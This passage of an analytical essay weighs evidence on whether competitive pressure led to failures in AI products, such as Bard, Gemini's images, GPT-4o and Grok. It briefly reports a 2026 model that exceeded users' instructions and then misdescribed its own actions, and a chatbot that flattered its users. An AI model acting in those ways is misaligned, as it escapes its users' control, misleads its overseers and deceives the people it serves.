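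After ChatGPT launched that November, the annoyance turned into alarm. Allyn (2024) describes the launch as the start of an arms race among big technology companies to release AI systems they had been studying in private. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) gives the most detailed account of what changed at Google. It reprints a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

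According to these workers, Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022 and decided that the public might forgive flaws in products it called experiments. Google scored its products' readiness in several categories. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the responsible innovation group that child safety still had to reach 100 per cent. But for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" at launch.

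Google then asked employees to try Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. One called it "a pathological liar", and another said its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February 2023 an employee posted "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal group, where nearly 7,000 people saw it. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they judged that Bard was not ready. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards.

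People familiar with the matter said Gennai had overruled the evaluation. She replied that she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards. The accounts differ on her role, but both describe a critical review followed by a launch. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* adds an unnamed source's claim that she edited the reviewers' answers. Its headline mentions Gemini, but the article describes a review of Bard.

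This is good evidence that competition changed Google's decisions, although some employees thought the safety checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than its rivals, and Google said responsible AI was still a top priority. It is unclear how much a delay would have improved Bard, since language models still produced false statements long after 2023, but a delay would have kept the version that failed the review away from the public.

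The evidence applies only partly to image generators. Lower standards for fairness would allow the release of a generator that drew only White doctors. Gemini had the opposite fault because Google overcorrected for that bias.

### Was Gemini rushed?

Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, argued in February 2024 that Google's AI was too rushed, not too "woke". Her explanation is appealing because it accounts for how a company with Google's resources could miss such an obvious error. Other journalists described the pressure in general terms, as when Fortune (2024) wrote that investors were pushing companies like Google to deploy their AI tools quickly.

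The evidence that Google hurried comes from sources of very different quality, and much of it isn't about pictures:

| Evidence | Who provided it | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders approved the launch after a critical review | Gennai, by name | Bard |
| A fairness score of 80 or 85 per cent might be enough | Gennai's words at an internal meeting, quoted by Insurance Journal | New AI products in general |
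| Gennai edited the reviewers' answers | One unnamed former employee | Bard |
| Google didn't test thoroughly | Brin, by name | Gemini's pictures |
| Staff probably lacked time or resources | Dave Willner, by name, but guessing from outside | Gemini's pictures |
| The team had warnings about "overdiversification" | Solana's unnamed employees | Gemini's pictures |
| Investors wanted quick launches | Journalists' interpretation | Google's AI products |

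None of this shows that Google shortened the tests of Gemini's pictures because of a rival. In the remarks that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, Brin complained about the testing but didn't explain its shortcomings. Experts in The Guardian's *‘We Definitely Messed Up’* (2024) also thought Google hadn't tested Gemini thoroughly, but they were judging the result, not the schedule. In its own explanation, Google promised "extensive testing" before Gemini generated pictures of people again, which suggests that the first round had fallen short, but Google didn't blame haste.

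OpenAI's announcement of Sora, its video generator, can't have hurried the release of Gemini's image feature. OpenAI announced Sora on 15 February 2024, and Fortune wrote that the troublesome version of Gemini came out the same day. But Associated Press dated the image feature to about three weeks before the pause on 22 February, which puts its release at the start of the month.

Google's position in the race may matter more than any single launch. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states its main finding in its title, and Google was behind in early 2024. An idealised experiment can make this mechanism more believable, but it can't show what happened to the tests at Google.

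A columnist in HotAir's *Google's Problems Are Worse Than I Thought* (2024) had planned to blame haste. After users probed Gemini's written answers, the columnist decided that Google had programmed it to avoid offending people on the far left. I don't think one explanation rules out the other. A company's values can determine which mistake its product makes, and the company can then miss that mistake because it rushed the launch.

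Trying a few historical prompts takes minutes, but Google took six months to begin restoring pictures of people. If Google's only mistake was not trying such prompts, a very short delay to the release would have been enough to find the fault. If Solana's sources are right, Google had already been warned, and extra weeks would have helped only if somebody had acted on the warning.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

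In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) described a cut from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, while OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. An unnamed current tester called this "reckless".

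Both articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so they count as one source. That report was about large language models, and the campaigners' main worry was catastrophic harm, such as help with bioweapons. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o's image generation a few weeks earlier, but neither article says how long anyone tested it.

OpenAI's revised safety framework, from the same month, is firmer evidence that the company was thinking about its rivals. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

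OpenAI's safety framework is a written plan for responding to release pressure, but OpenAI designed it for severe harms, which wouldn't include a stereotyped picture of a doctor. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, which made the framework less relevant to faked pictures.

OpenAI's decisions about particular products give the theory less support. It released DALL·E 2 in stages over several months. Its stated reasons for launching DALL·E 3 with weaker prompt rewriting didn't include a rival or a deadline, though competition could still have influenced the choice, since a slow generator might lose users to a faster one. A longer schedule might not have prevented the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI had no test for flattery.

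### What a launch can gain and lose

Companies have good commercial reasons to release image generators. DALL·E 2, a standalone image product, grew from about 400 users in the spring of 2022 to more than 3 million by November. The effect of adding image generation to a chatbot that people already use for other things is harder to measure. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) reported that Gemini's regular users had more than doubled in a year to 900 million. That figure doesn't show how many people came for image generation, and Google had also been building Gemini into its most important products.

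A bad launch can also be costly. Alphabet lost $80 billion in market value in a single day after Gemini's failure, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet faces 'clear and present danger' of falling short in AI* (2024). Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reported a fall of $96.9 billion, or 5.4 per cent, since the pause. The two figures overlap, and because share prices move for many reasons, the failure may not explain all of either loss.

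If Google's managers had foreseen a loss like this, a month's delay would have seemed minor by comparison. The loss is therefore evidence against the idea that they knowingly risked releasing a model that produced the Viking images, but not that they hurried and missed the problem. The loss may also have added to the pressure on Google. Bloomberg wrote that Alphabet's investors cared only about whether the company could get AI right, and a manager could conclude that Google should be more careful or that it had to catch up faster. The damage doesn't seem to have lasted, given Gemini's growth since then.

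### Failures that nobody rushed

Stereotyping is the hardest of the failures to attribute to rushed releases. OpenAI's unfiltered version of GLIDE tended to depict chief executives as men, although it was an internal experiment that OpenAI wasn't preparing to launch. Imagen's researchers worried about bias in their model, which Google then kept from the public. Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, showed similar biases, though its developer was also competing for attention. The most likely common cause is the training data, which postponing a launch doesn't change.

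Time alone hasn't fixed such problems either. In 2015, Google's photo software labelled a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas". Three years later, Google said it hadn't fixed the underlying technology and had instead removed all results for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey", according to Insurance Journal. The software labels pictures rather than making them, but three years is far longer than any delay that critics of the later launches have asked for. Adobe's customers complained about misplaced diversity in Firefly's pictures in May 2023, and a reporter got the same kind of pictures from it the next year.

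Someone who blames competition could answer that companies don't use the time they have because they are working on the next release. That may well be true, but then competition affects how companies assign their staff rather than when they launch, and the remedy would be to put more people on the problem, not to delay the launch.

Grok's sexualised edits are different again, because looser limits were part of what xAI was selling. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, describes Grok as famous for its "spicy" mode and weaker guardrails than ChatGPT's. A company that wants to take users from larger rivals can offer what they refuse to make. This kind of competition fits the part of the definition about launching with fewer limits. But a shortage of time doesn't fit this case, because xAI staff had seen requests to undress people for more than half a year before the surge.

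### What OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI delayed or dropped several products in 2026, so competition doesn't make every launch inevitable. The most relevant example is ChatGPT's "adult mode", which Altman announced in October 2025 for release that December. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Pushes Back ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ As It Reworks Personalisation*, he then reportedly issued a "code red" telling staff to concentrate on the core product, and adult mode was delayed. If he was responding to rivals, competition slowed the release of a risky feature in this case.

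OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. OpenAI still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

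Parameter reports that the feature would have allowed explicit text but not explicit images, audio or video, so we can learn little from its delay about how OpenAI treats images. The delay may show that one company's failure can make another more careful. Thubron thinks Grok's undressing scandal gave OpenAI's investors good reason to worry, but that link is his inference, and OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over users' suicides.

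OpenAI also closed its Sora video app that week, and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney collapsed. Sora made pictures of people and had already caused disputes over consent, but the reports attribute the closure to a change of business plan. Thubron describes a turn towards business customers and away from "side quests", while Parameter mentions robotics and simulation. Closing a product to free up staff doesn't necessarily mean that a company is choosing safety over speed.

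The September cancellation was a clearer choice of safety over speed. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the release of a new model because tests found that it could exceed a user's instructions and then describe its own actions inaccurately. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the launch had been due in October. So a bad test result can stop a launch even in a crowded market. This would help with image generators only if a company ran the relevant test and treated a bad result as a reason to stop. OpenAI's image system cards from the same year report no test for stereotypes or historical accuracy.

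### Grading the cases

The grades below rate the evidence that release pressure caused each failure. Gemini is the hardest to grade. The evidence that Google as a whole was under pressure is strong, but the link between that pressure and the pictures depends on Brin's remark about testing, outsiders' guesses, and anonymous accounts that point more to ignored warnings than to a shortage of time.

| Case | Evidence | Reason |
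| --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotyped professions, 2022 to 2026 | Weak | Research models had the same skews without a launch to prepare for, and the skews persisted for years |
| DALL·E 3's weaker prompt rewriting, 2023 | Weak | OpenAI cited latency, performance and user experience, with no mention of a rival or a deadline |
| Bard's false and dangerous answers, 2023 | Strong | Internal documents and a named official describe a launch after a critical review, during a declared response to ChatGPT |
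| Gemini's historical pictures, 2024 | Moderate | Google was hurrying to catch up and tested poorly, but no document ties the poor testing to the hurry |
| Firefly's historical pictures, 2023 to 2024 | Weak | Adobe had months of complaints to act on, and nobody has reported a shortened test |
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | Weak | OpenAI had no test for it and overruled its testers; the report of shorter tests concerned other risks |
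| Grok's sexualised edits, 2025 to 2026 | Moderate for looser limits, weak for haste | Fewer limits set Grok apart from its rivals, but xAI had months in which to add the missing check |
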